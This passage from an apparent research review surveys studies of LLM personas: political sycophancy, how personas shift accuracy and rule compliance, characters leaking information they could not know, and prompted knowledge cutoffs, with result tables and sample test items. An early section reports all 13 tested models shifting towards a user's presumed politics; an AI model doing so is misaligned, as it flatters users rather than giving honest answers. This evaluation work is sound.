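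The effect of a persona or worldview should also be larger than the effect of an irrelevant change in wording. Rephrasing the instructions moved Mistral 7B's average position on the social axis by about 1.5 points, while the left-libertarian label moved it less, by 1.25 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, rephrasing moved the average by about 0.5 points and the two labels moved it by 1.9 and 7.2, so the labels clearly mattered for that model.

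Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had models write short commentaries on policy news items instead of answering the questionnaire. Three judge models placed each commentary on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Five of the tested models also wrote as a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona taken from a typology of American voters. The prompts varied in whether the user revealed a political identity and whether they stated an opinion.

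The assigned persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in the position a model took, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user then moved the model from that position. A model playing a committed conservative therefore starts with an answer further to the right, but the user moves it about as far as they would without the persona. The judges were only moderately reliable here, with a correlation of 0.63 between their average scores and human ratings on 100 responses.

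These results also mean that a description of the user can distort a test of the model's persona. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models without assigning them personas, and all 13 moved towards the presumed politics of a user who gave only an identity. The models that moved most in response to an identity tended to move least in response to a stated opinion, so the two effects need separate checks.

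Factual answers can also change with the prompt's description of the user. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models lost up to 55% of their usual accuracy on biomedical research questions when the prompt described a user whose background was unrelated to the question. Comparisons of two personas should therefore use the same user description in both conditions.

### Voice and substance in longer work

People who assign a persona usually want a piece of work, such as a plan or a guideline, and voice is harder to separate from substance in such work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from public collections of real conversations in which the user had given the model a role. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same formatting rules to both versions. Eight models then worked on each version for three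 to five turns with a simulated user.

A judge model graded the content against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The researchers generated the checklist from the version without the role and used it to grade both versions, so an answer could not gain marks just for sounding like a cardiologist. They scored style separately, and only for the answers with a persona. The style scores covered "register" (tone, genre and technical vocabulary) and "perspective" (the experience, priorities and value judgments of the assigned role). A program checked the formatting rules.

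The first three columns of figures below show the change the persona caused, in percentage points of each scale. The last two show scores out of 100 for answers with the persona.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Following explicit rules | Register | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 | 87 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 | 90 | 76 |
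| Qwen3.5 35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 | 91 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 | 93 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 | 91 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 | 92 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 | 92 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 | 76 | 47 |

Every model scored higher on reproducing a role's register than on reproducing its perspective, by 13 to 29 points. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 91 for sounding like the role and 68 for bringing the role's outlook to the task. The judge agreed well with human annotators about perspective but poorly about register, so Ji and colleagues treat the register scores as descriptive only. The size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same in all eight models.

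The substance changed as well. In one example, a user asked for a method and code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the user added "as a data scientist", the model warned that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, and it adapted the treatment rules accordingly. Its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. Those four words contain no medical information, so the model must already have had this knowledge without using it in the first answer, which means a persona can bring out knowledge as well as hide it.

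The gains from a role vary a lot between models. The four Qwen models improved most, Llama barely improved in depth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse at producing complete procedures. The main judge was a Qwen model, which might have biased its scores towards Qwen models. But when models from three other companies rescored 200 pairs, their scores also showed gains in depth and procedure. The gains remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

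Strict compliance with explicit rules fell by 17 to 30 points when models were given a persona. This is the most secure result, because it appeared in every model and did not depend on a judge's opinion. Compliance fell more for rules about the body of the text than for rules about its outer form, so a model with a persona might still begin and end a document correctly while breaking a rule about what goes in between. If another program has to read the output, it may be safer to leave the persona out.

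Models given personas also tended to add more concrete details that nothing in the prompt supported. In the largest Qwen model, a third of these details were statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or similar. The increase was small and disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, so personas seem to cause it by making answers more elaborate. They didn't check whether the details were false.

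### Whether expert personas improve accuracy

An answer with more expert depth can still be wrong. In Ji and colleagues' study, whether a persona appeared to raise or lower factual correctness depended on the judge model's family. Questions with known answers are a better test of correctness than a judge model's ratings.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas, in shorter and longer versions, on six models. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where a model grades longer answers out of ten, a matching expert persona raised the score in five of eight categories, with the largest gains in extracting information (+0.65) and in science and technology (+0.60). It lowered the score by 0.65 in coding and by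 less in mathematics and the humanities.

One of the failures was on an easy question, the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36. With the persona of a mathematics expert, its answer listed the number of outcomes with a total below 3 as nine, when there is only one.

Hu and colleagues attribute the split to when a model learns each ability. They argue that a persona helps with what post-training teaches, such as format and tone, but interferes with knowledge from pretraining, perhaps because it shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. The MMLU result fits this, but the categories seem sorted to suit the explanation. They class mathematics as a pretraining ability because it relies on logic, yet they class reasoning, which improved, as a matter of formatting.

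At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that a judge can reward a well-organised answer, whereas organisation earns no marks on a multiple-choice test. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona adds no facts but brings the answer closer to what the judge expects. This would also explain why expert personas can improve a judge's ratings without improving scores against an answer key.

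The effect of a persona also depends on the kind of model. Two of the six had learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length. In both, every persona raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field, and a matching expert did no better than a random one. The extra text seems to have helped, rather than the expertise. A test therefore needs irrelevant personas as controls. If telling a model its favourite colour changes its accuracy as much as calling it a biologist, the expertise is not the cause. *Principled Personas* (2025) describes a test of nine models that includes invented names, favourite colours and experts in the wrong subject.

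Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, looked at how training makes models more or less sensitive to personas. They define a stability score for model m on test d, where a is the accuracy with persona p:

PSS(m, d) = minₚ a(m, p, d) / maxₚ a(m, p, d)

The researchers trained copies of one model in several ways and tested them with 16 personas on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They scored each model for stability, where 1 means that the best and worst personas are equally accurate. The original model scored 0.62 and solved 28.6% of the problems with its worst persona. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised these figures to 0.68 and 34.0%. Also adding a random persona to each training prompt raised them to 0.82 and 41.0%.

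A model's stability score can rise because it gets worse with its better personas. This partly explains why ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers raised stability to 0.81 while average accuracy fell from 42.5% to 34.6%.

Rewarding correct answers can also weaken the persona. Oh and colleagues model this by supposing that a prompt c first makes the model likely to write in some style s, and that training then changes the probability of each style:

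π*(s | c) ∝ π₀(s | c) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ(s, x)]

Here π₀ is the probability of the style before training, μ is the chance that reasoning in that style solves problem x, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. A style that never leads to a right answer gets a factor of 1, and a style that always does gets e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 if β is 0.5. Training therefore favours competent styles over ones like a five-year-old's way of doing mathematics.

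The evidence suggests this loss of character but doesn't establish it. A judge compared two models playing a kindergartener on the same problems. It found Llama 3.1 8B more childlike in 50% of comparisons and the much larger Qwen3 32B, which had been through this kind of training, more childlike in 33%. But the two models also differ in many other ways. In the controlled experiment, rewarding correct answers lowered the score for staying in character only from 3.19 to 3.06, and adding personas to the training raised it to 3.41.

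### Reasoning towards a conclusion

A persona can change an answer without changing how the model reasons. A model asked what a conservative thinks of a tax cut may just produce the usual conservative view. To show that the reasoning has changed, a test must give the model a problem or some evidence and check whether the persona affects how the model handles it.

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an early example, tested ChatGPT-3.5 on reasoning problems while assigning it personas that should have made no difference. The model scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the gap appeared in 96% of the problem sets. It could solve many of the problems it missed, since it did so in the able-bodied persona, but stereotyped assumptions about disability interfered. ChatGPT-3.5 is now old, and the size of the effect may be different in current models, but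 the comparison shows that a persona can prevent a model from using reasoning it is capable of.

Partisan personas might have a subtler effect. People engage in motivated reasoning when they weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they already want, such as their party's position. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) concluded that models do this too when assigned personas with traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*.

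Pate and colleagues repeated four political experiments that other researchers had run on 8,558 people in total. In one of them, participants read about a 2007 energy law and learned which parties supported it. Those who also learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models, mostly without a persona, and requested 3,574 responses from each.

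The researchers then checked whether the conditions raised and lowered the models' support for a policy as they had people's. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of results put the conditions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest value for any model in any experiment was 0.53, and most were below 0.35. Many models also declined to give an opinion, and only three of the ten answered often enough for the researchers to analyse all four experiments.

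The difference in prompts explains much of the apparent conflict. A model without an assigned party has no partisan position to defend, so Pate and colleagues' main results are little evidence about partisan personas. In one check, they gave some of the models personas whose party, ideology and other details matched those of the original participants. The personas changed the models' answers, but the pattern still did not resemble the human one (every tau was below 0.24). This check covered only the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, which varied how politicised the scientific information was. It did not cover the experiments with party endorsements, where a partisan persona would have the most to react to.

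The two papers also set different standards, so both findings could be right. A persona could make a model judge evidence in a partisan way without making it respond to an experimenter's cues as people do. If so, a builder could not rely on a partisan persona to predict how real partisans would react to a new message.

In two of Pate and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the arguments for and against a policy as well as the policy itself. People's opinions closely followed their ratings of the arguments across conditions, with a tau of 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. For GPT-4o mini, the values were 0.53 and 0.39, which suggests that its opinion did not come mainly from weighing the arguments. When prompted to give its reasoning before its answer, the values rose to 0.79 and 0.65. Most of the other models tested this way also improved, although their opinions still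 did not follow the human pattern. A test that allows only a numerical answer may therefore miss reasoning that the model would do if it had room to write.

A more direct test would give a persona the same table of figures twice, with the labels swapped. In one version, crime falls in the cities that banned handguns, and in the other it falls in the cities that did not. If a model playing an opponent of gun control reads the table correctly only when the figures support the character's view, the persona has changed how the model handles evidence. The model's written explanation can't show whether this happened, because the model may write that in character too. The model should also read both tables without a persona, since a default political leaning could make it misread one of them.

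## Testing whether a character uses information it could not have

A persona can limit what a character knows as well as what it thinks. Shao and colleagues trained their historical characters with protective scenes meant to prevent what they call "character hallucination", such as an ancient Roman writing Python when a user asks for it. The term is slightly misleading, because the code may be correct even though the character could not have written it.

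A character can reveal information while denying that it has any, as ChatGPT's Beethoven did. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, playing Isaac Newton, denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time but still seemed familiar with her work in chemistry.

The forbidden information can come from the model's weights, as it does for the Roman, or from its input. The second case often occurs in games, where the program records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, then passes this record to a model that writes dialogue for one character at a time. The input may therefore include a secret that the character never heard. This kind of leak is easier to test for because researchers control exactly what is in the input.

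### The twin-scene test

Zhang (2026) tested 480 scenes of this kind in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. Psychologists use "curse of knowledge" to mean people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

A character might name the right hiding place by luck. To measure how often this happens, Zhang wrote each scene in two versions, or twins, that differ only in a hidden fact about an object and a place. A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own version, and it uses the foil if it names one from the other version. The score for a reply is

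D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I is 1 if the reply names the item and 0 if it doesn't. Net use is the average of D over all the scenes and both versions, in percentage points. Suppose the hiding place is the basement in one version and the garage in the other, and the model always guesses the basement. It scores 1 in the first version and −1 in the second, so its net use is zero. Net use reaches 100 only if every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's.

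In one scene, Qwen3.5-9B plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. The only event in the scene record is Alex saying that the glove is in the church, and a field marks this speech as inaudible to Mira. Asked what information Mira got about the item and its location, the model replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In the twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and the model, as Mira, claimed to have heard about the broom. Each reply contains the fact from its own version and not the other's, so D is 1 both times. In separate calls, Zhang showed the model each version and asked whether Mira had heard Alex, and it correctly answered "No" both times.

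A character that never reveals anything would have zero net use, so the test also needs scenes in which the character is allowed to speak. Zhang changed the field to mark Alex's speech as audible and measured how often the character passed on the information, which the paper calls permitted use.

The scoring uses fixed rules rather than a model judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 773 of 782 replies. But net use is an average, so it cannot show which individual replies used information the character could not have.

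### Speech the character cannot understand or hear

Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. The characters came from a role-playing game. In some scenes, people spoke Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which were not on the character's list of languages. In others, they spoke English marked as inaudible in the record.

Net use was 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 points for speech it could not hear. Every model scored above 45 in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the target.

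The companion's question explains only part of this. For foreign speech, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the people had said, and still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

Most models correctly identified what the character could not hear or understand. Ten of the 11 said in 87% to 100% of scenes that the character could not understand the foreign speech, but net use in the scenes they got right was still 68 points. One reply denied understanding the speech and then repeated part of its content: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." The exceptions were GLM-4.7-Flash, which said every time that the character understood, and two models that often misread the inaudibility marking.

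*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap when models reasoned about other people. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. Several leading models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, were over 95% accurate at judging whether the characters in these stories knew about the problem. They were much less accurate at predicting what the characters would do, such as whether Mary would pay for the can or report the mould.

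Zhang's models did better when told more directly what the character could not understand, but not well enough. Compared with a list of the character's languages, a field saying that the character did not understand the speech lowered net use by 22 points. A sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered it by 33 points, but even then net use fell below 20 points in only three models.

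The wording also affected which boundary seemed weaker. When a field marked both boundaries in the same way, unheard speech leaked 27 points more than foreign speech. But unheard speech leaked less when the scene description said it was inaudible than foreign speech did with only the language list. Comparing boundaries therefore means little unless the prompts express them in the same way.

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. These models still passed on permitted information about 99% of the time, so they weren't simply withholding everything. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 points when the prompt gave only the language list. Size alone does not explain why the open-weight models leaked more, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight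 model, scored 71 and 78.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

In a second study, Zhang used simpler scene records and added actions the character could not see and messages it could not read. On 96 new scenes with invented characters, the 11 open-weight models had a net use of 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages.

A model that avoids using one kind of information its character could not have may still use another. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech its character could not understand, but in most replies it repeated private messages and speech the character had not heard. Builders therefore need to test each kind of hidden information their system contains.

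The leaks also affected what characters did. When Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from place B to place A made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose A. In a stealth game, this could produce a guard who never mentions the player's hiding place but walks straight to it. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points after four unrelated exchanges when the original event stayed in the context.

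### Why the input format matters

Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was 51 percentage points in the first study but only 4 in the second study's first set of scenes. To find out why, Zhang put four features of the first study's prompts into the second study's prompts, one at a time and then all together. The table shows the net use for some of the models.

| Model | Second study's prompt | New system prompt | New character sheet | New record layout | New question | All four |
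|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 | not run | 21 |

None of these changes lets the character hear the speech, but a new layout alone made Gemma leak, and a new character sheet alone made Qwen leak. Both effects recurred on new scenes, where the layout raised Gemma's leakage from 0 to 96 points and the character sheet raised Qwen's from 6 to 72. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes.

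Zhang concludes that models can learn to respect a boundary in one format without learning to respect it in another. The experiment doesn't explain why Gemma is sensitive to the layout and Qwen to the character sheet, so a builder can't easily predict which change will cause problems. It is safer to test a character with the exact prompt template users will get, and to retest whenever the template changes.

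### Writing as the author, and thinking first

Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters fail to notice. Zhang suggests that models may leak such information into a character's lines because they continue the scene from this all-seeing point of view. If so, a model asked to write the character's line as the scene's author should leak about as much as one asked to play the character.

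Net use was 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech in role-play, and still 76 and 81 when the model wrote as the author. Marks and colleagues' comparison of the model to an author allows for an author who knows more than the character, but these models often had the character use what only the author knew. The result fits Zhang's explanation but does not prove it, because Zhang did not examine the models' activations.

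Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points and permitted use by 9.

Writing out their reasoning before replying helped most of the models little. Across seven open-weight models, net use barely changed for foreign speech and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Nearly all of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, with net use rising from 63 to 89. In one case its reasoning described two people gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply still gave the wallet's location. Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use on foreign speech did fall, from 26 to 3 points, when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

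### Showing the model only what the character observes

The most reliable remedy was to keep the secret out of the model's input. Zhang's "character view" keeps every event in the scene record that the character can perceive and replaces the others with whatever the character could still notice, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This reduced average net use from 61 points to zero without reducing permitted use, and the hidden fact no longer influenced where characters searched.

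Deleting the hidden events also stopped the leaks, but it removed even the part that characters could have noticed. They mentioned that part only 32% of the time, compared with 100% under the character view.

Asking a model to do the filtering was less reliable. With one prompt, the model listed what the character could perceive and then answered from the list. This reduced net use by 65% on average, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. When models instead rewrote the scene for the character, they often removed permitted information too. Qwen3.8-27B replaced a Japanese sentence with "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese.

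Some systems already build the input this way. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a game engine that gives each player's model the public events, that player's private events and the legal moves. Only the werewolves can see who the other werewolves are. The engine converts this information to plain text before giving it to the model, so the model cannot follow a reference back to a hidden part of the game.

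A novel doesn't come with a record of what each character could know, so somebody has to create one. For *Staying In Character* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract facts from eight novels and label which characters could know each one, then checked the labels themselves. Inspector Lestrade, for example, should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere. The system correctly refused 81.2% of questions about things the character could not know when it used the labels, compared with 49.8% when it had the same stored facts without them. The labels also raised accuracy from 55.0% to 68.1% on questions the character should be able to answer.

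Restricting the input can also bring a character's scores closer to those of the people it represents. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told models to take reading tests as typical Norwegian pupils aged 10 or 11. The models scored 96% to 99%, while real pupils scored 69%. They then had each model note down at most four facts from the text and answer without seeing the text again, which reduced the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the pupils from 28 points to 4. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well, so the improvement seems to come from limiting how much the model can see, and it doesn't show that the model reads as a child does.

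Filtering out information a character couldn't have will probably make some simulations look less successful. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that models did better in social simulations when one model could see everything than when each had only its own character's information. Seeing everything makes the task easier, but people in real conversations can't see what others privately know.

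Filtering also depends on a correct record of who can perceive what. Zhang's scenes were short and had one hidden fact each, so they don't show how well filtering works in a long story where characters pick up hints and pass on rumours. Filtering also cannot remove information the model learned in training.

### Recognising a boundary and respecting it

Knowledge in the weights is the subject of Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, a test with 40 real and fictional characters from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. It asks historical characters about modern concepts, such as smartphones, and about more recent people and fictional characters from the same region. (Leaks of later history raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

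Han and colleagues tested whether a model fails to recognise the limits of a character's knowledge or recognises them and answers anyway. They asked two questions in separate conversations. In one, a model playing William Shakespeare must say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit* (he doesn't). In the other, it must say who taught Harmon to play chess, choosing from four answers and "I cannot answer that question". If the model says that Shakespeare doesn't know Harmon but picks one of the four answers in the other conversation, it has recognised the limit of his knowledge and answered anyway.

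The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns divide the cases in which the model picked an answer.

| Model | Declined to answer | Recognised the boundary | Recognised it but answered | Did not recognise it and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 86.9 | 50.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4 | 94.0 | 33.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 94.1 | 52.0 | 10.5 |
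| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1 | 87.8 | 37.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.5 | 62.6 | 24.7 | 15.8 |

In all six models, most failures came after the model had recognised the boundary. Questions about people and characters were harder than questions about modern concepts. GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary but answered anyway on 87.8% of the questions about people and characters, compared with 4.5% of those about modern concepts.

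When the model answers a question that its character could not answer, it may be leaking what it knows or picking a wrong option. Han and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the model recognised the boundary and then chose the true answer. They also asked the model the same question while it played Harmon, to check that it knew the fact. GPT-5.5 chose the true answer in 519 cases and passed the check in 510 of them, which is strong evidence that it was using its own knowledge. GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 60 cases, although it answered out of bounds on roughly 570 of the questions about people and characters. Most of its failures were therefore wrong answers, which look more like a tendency to answer when it should decline than a failure to hold back a fact.

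The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the model both to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say. For a question about Beth Harmon, these are different options.

When GPT-4o first had to say whether the character knew the person, and then answered the factual question in the same conversation, it declined 80.6% of the questions, up from 10.4%. Han and colleagues point out that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no". Someone building a character may not mind, as long as the character stops using information it could not have, but the method needs an extra question for every topic that might come up.

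Another option is to have a second model check the first. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes work in progress on such a supervisor, which estimates how likely a person with the character's background is to know a fact. It would accept the answer with that probability and otherwise have the first model answer again without the fact. This suits simulated populations, where only some people with a given background know a given fact.

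The failures also varied by the character's region. Averaged across the models, the rate of recognising a boundary but answering anyway was highest for Spanish characters, at 56% to 59% depending on the method of averaging, and lowest for Korean ones, at 37% to 39%. Han and colleagues suggest that models have more knowledge of well-documented Western figures, which makes that knowledge harder to suppress. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the rate was higher for Spanish characters than for English-speaking ones. The pattern also didn't hold for every model, as Qwen3 8B had its highest rate with the Korean characters. With only eight characters per region, the choice of characters could account for some of the differences.

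All these scores count declining as the correct response, but whether it is correct is partly a matter of taste. *Concept Incongruence*, a 2025 paper on characters asked about events after their deaths, notes that people may disagree about what such a character should do. A history teacher would want Shakespeare to be baffled by a smartphone, but a comedy writer might want him to have opinions about it. The builder has to decide how the character should respond before a test can count an answer as a leak.

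### Leaks in ratings

A character's answers can also depend on knowledge it should not have, even if it never states that knowledge. This matters for simulated surveys, where a persona who has never heard of a product should rate it like any other unfamiliar product.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 178 obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb", and told each persona that it had never heard of the item. When two of the five models were asked directly about 24 of the real items, their personas never claimed to know one. But across all five models, which came from OpenAI and Google, personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared in every model, but it was small compared with the gap of at least 2.8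 points between expert personas' ratings of good and bad items.

The average difference for real items with a bad record was only 0.08 points, but this apparent lack of a leak came from two opposite effects that largely cancelled out. For household chemicals and food additives, where the question was fairly directly about the known hazard, personas rated the real item 0.36 points lower than its invented twin, perhaps because the model knew about the hazard. For brands and civic organisations, where the question was less direct, they rated the real item 0.44 points higher, perhaps because a real name seemed more trustworthy than an invented one. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the average, so it needs a new test.

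The names themselves could also explain some of the difference. Without a persona, models rated the invented twins of good items 0.79 points higher than the invented twins of bad items, so the names must carry some hint of quality. Using several invented twins for each real item would help separate the effect of the names from knowledge of the item.

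## Asking a modern model to answer from an earlier time

A model asked to answer from an earlier date has to ignore everything that happened afterwards, including the resulting changes in laws, prices and the meanings of words. This is more than a game scene may require, where a character might be unaware of only one fact. The model's knowledge of later years is in its weights rather than its input, so builders usually have to instruct it not to use that knowledge. Researchers call this a prompted knowledge cutoff. Historical characters need one, and so do researchers who test a model's forecasts on past events, because the model could otherwise recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

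### Direct and indirect questions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that they must assume they had learned nothing later. They then asked three kinds of question. The 675 factual questions had answers that changed at a known date, such as whether TikTok is accessible in India. Another 303 were about the meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" at a time when it could only mean the sound of a clock. The remaining 689, called counterfactual, were about something a later event had altered, but did not mention that event.

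DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on average on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the counterfactual questions. One counterfactual question asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The expected answer is 2020, when the Games were scheduled to take place. COVID-19 delayed them to 2021, so "2021" is a leak even if the model never mentions the pandemic. To answer correctly, the model has to identify that the 2021 date depends on something that happened after 2018, and then work out what people expected before.

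Models trained to reason at length did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% to 20% for GPT-4o. The differences on the other two sets were much smaller. Gao and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual questions need causal reasoning, while the factual ones mostly need recall. The prompts told every model to give only its answer, but a reasoning model still works through a problem before answering, so it had a chance to trace 2021 back to the pandemic.

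The scoring makes all these figures less certain. On the factual and counterfactual questions, a model succeeded if the instruction changed its answer. A model that switched from 2021 to 2024 would therefore pass if 2024 were among the options, and one that chose 2020 both times would fail. For word meanings, Gao and colleagues used a separate model to measure how similar each definition was to the old and new meanings, and calculated

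r = sim(old) / [sim(old) + sim(new)]

The model succeeded if r was even slightly higher with the instruction than without it. Rewording a definition at random would raise r about half the time, so a success rate of 70% is less impressive than it looks.

### Recalling the limit before answering

The models in that study are now old. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) also included GPT-4o in its tests, but its method improves on the plain instruction. The model first writes one or two short sentences, then answers. In "self-recall", it states its own cutoff, for example that its knowledge ends in December 2004. In "question-recall", it briefly summarizes relevant facts with their years.

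They also scored the counterfactual questions more strictly, counting only the answer that fits the cutoff as a success. The table shows the success rate under this rule.

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

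Self-recall alone produced most of the gain. On factual questions, the combined method raised Llama's score from 68.1% to 80.3% and GPT-4o's from 64.7% to 74.3%, but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's. Answers about word meanings improved little. In one example, a model told to use only knowledge from before 2003 still defined "flash mob" in the modern sense.

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, which seems to conflict with the success of reasoning models in the earlier study. Asai and colleagues suggest that writing at length leads a model to retrieve later facts, which then determine its answer. Models trained to reason may be better at noticing and discarding such facts, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

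Comparing scores between the two studies is risky. With the same prompt and the lenient rule, GPT-4o scored 14.4% in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference.

The sentences that models wrote before answering also show leaks that are not reflected in the scores. One test item was when YouTube launched its Partner Program, to be answered as if the model's knowledge ended in 2004, before YouTube existed. The expected answer was "Never launched". With the two recall steps in reverse order, a model wrote "As of 2004, YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program" and chose that option. The answer counts as correct, but nobody in 2004 could have written that sentence. Another model, reasoning step by step, gave the exact date in 2021 when El Salvador voted to adopt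 Bitcoin, then wrote that it had no information from after 2020. Its final answer was also correct.

Asai and colleagues built a second test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century, all of which Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. The plain instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time on average and the combined method 89.5%. However, the correct answer under a cutoff was always "No", so a prompt that made the model more likely to answer "No" in general would also have raised the score. Adding events from before the cutoff would show whether the model still answers "Yes" when it should.

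### Newer models and the wording of the limit

More recent models still leak later knowledge when told to answer as of an earlier date. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models about events that happened 1, 14 or 30 days after the stated cutoff, and counted a leak whenever the model gave the true outcome. GPT-5.4 leaked on 50% of questions at one day and 7% at 30 days. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked on 48% at one day and 5% at 30 days, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 44% at one day and 41% at 30 days.

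Some of the one-day leaks may be genuine forecasts, since people can often guess what will happen the next day. That would explain why the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude fall steeply as the gap grows. It doesn't explain Gemini's rate at 30 days, when guessing should be much harder.

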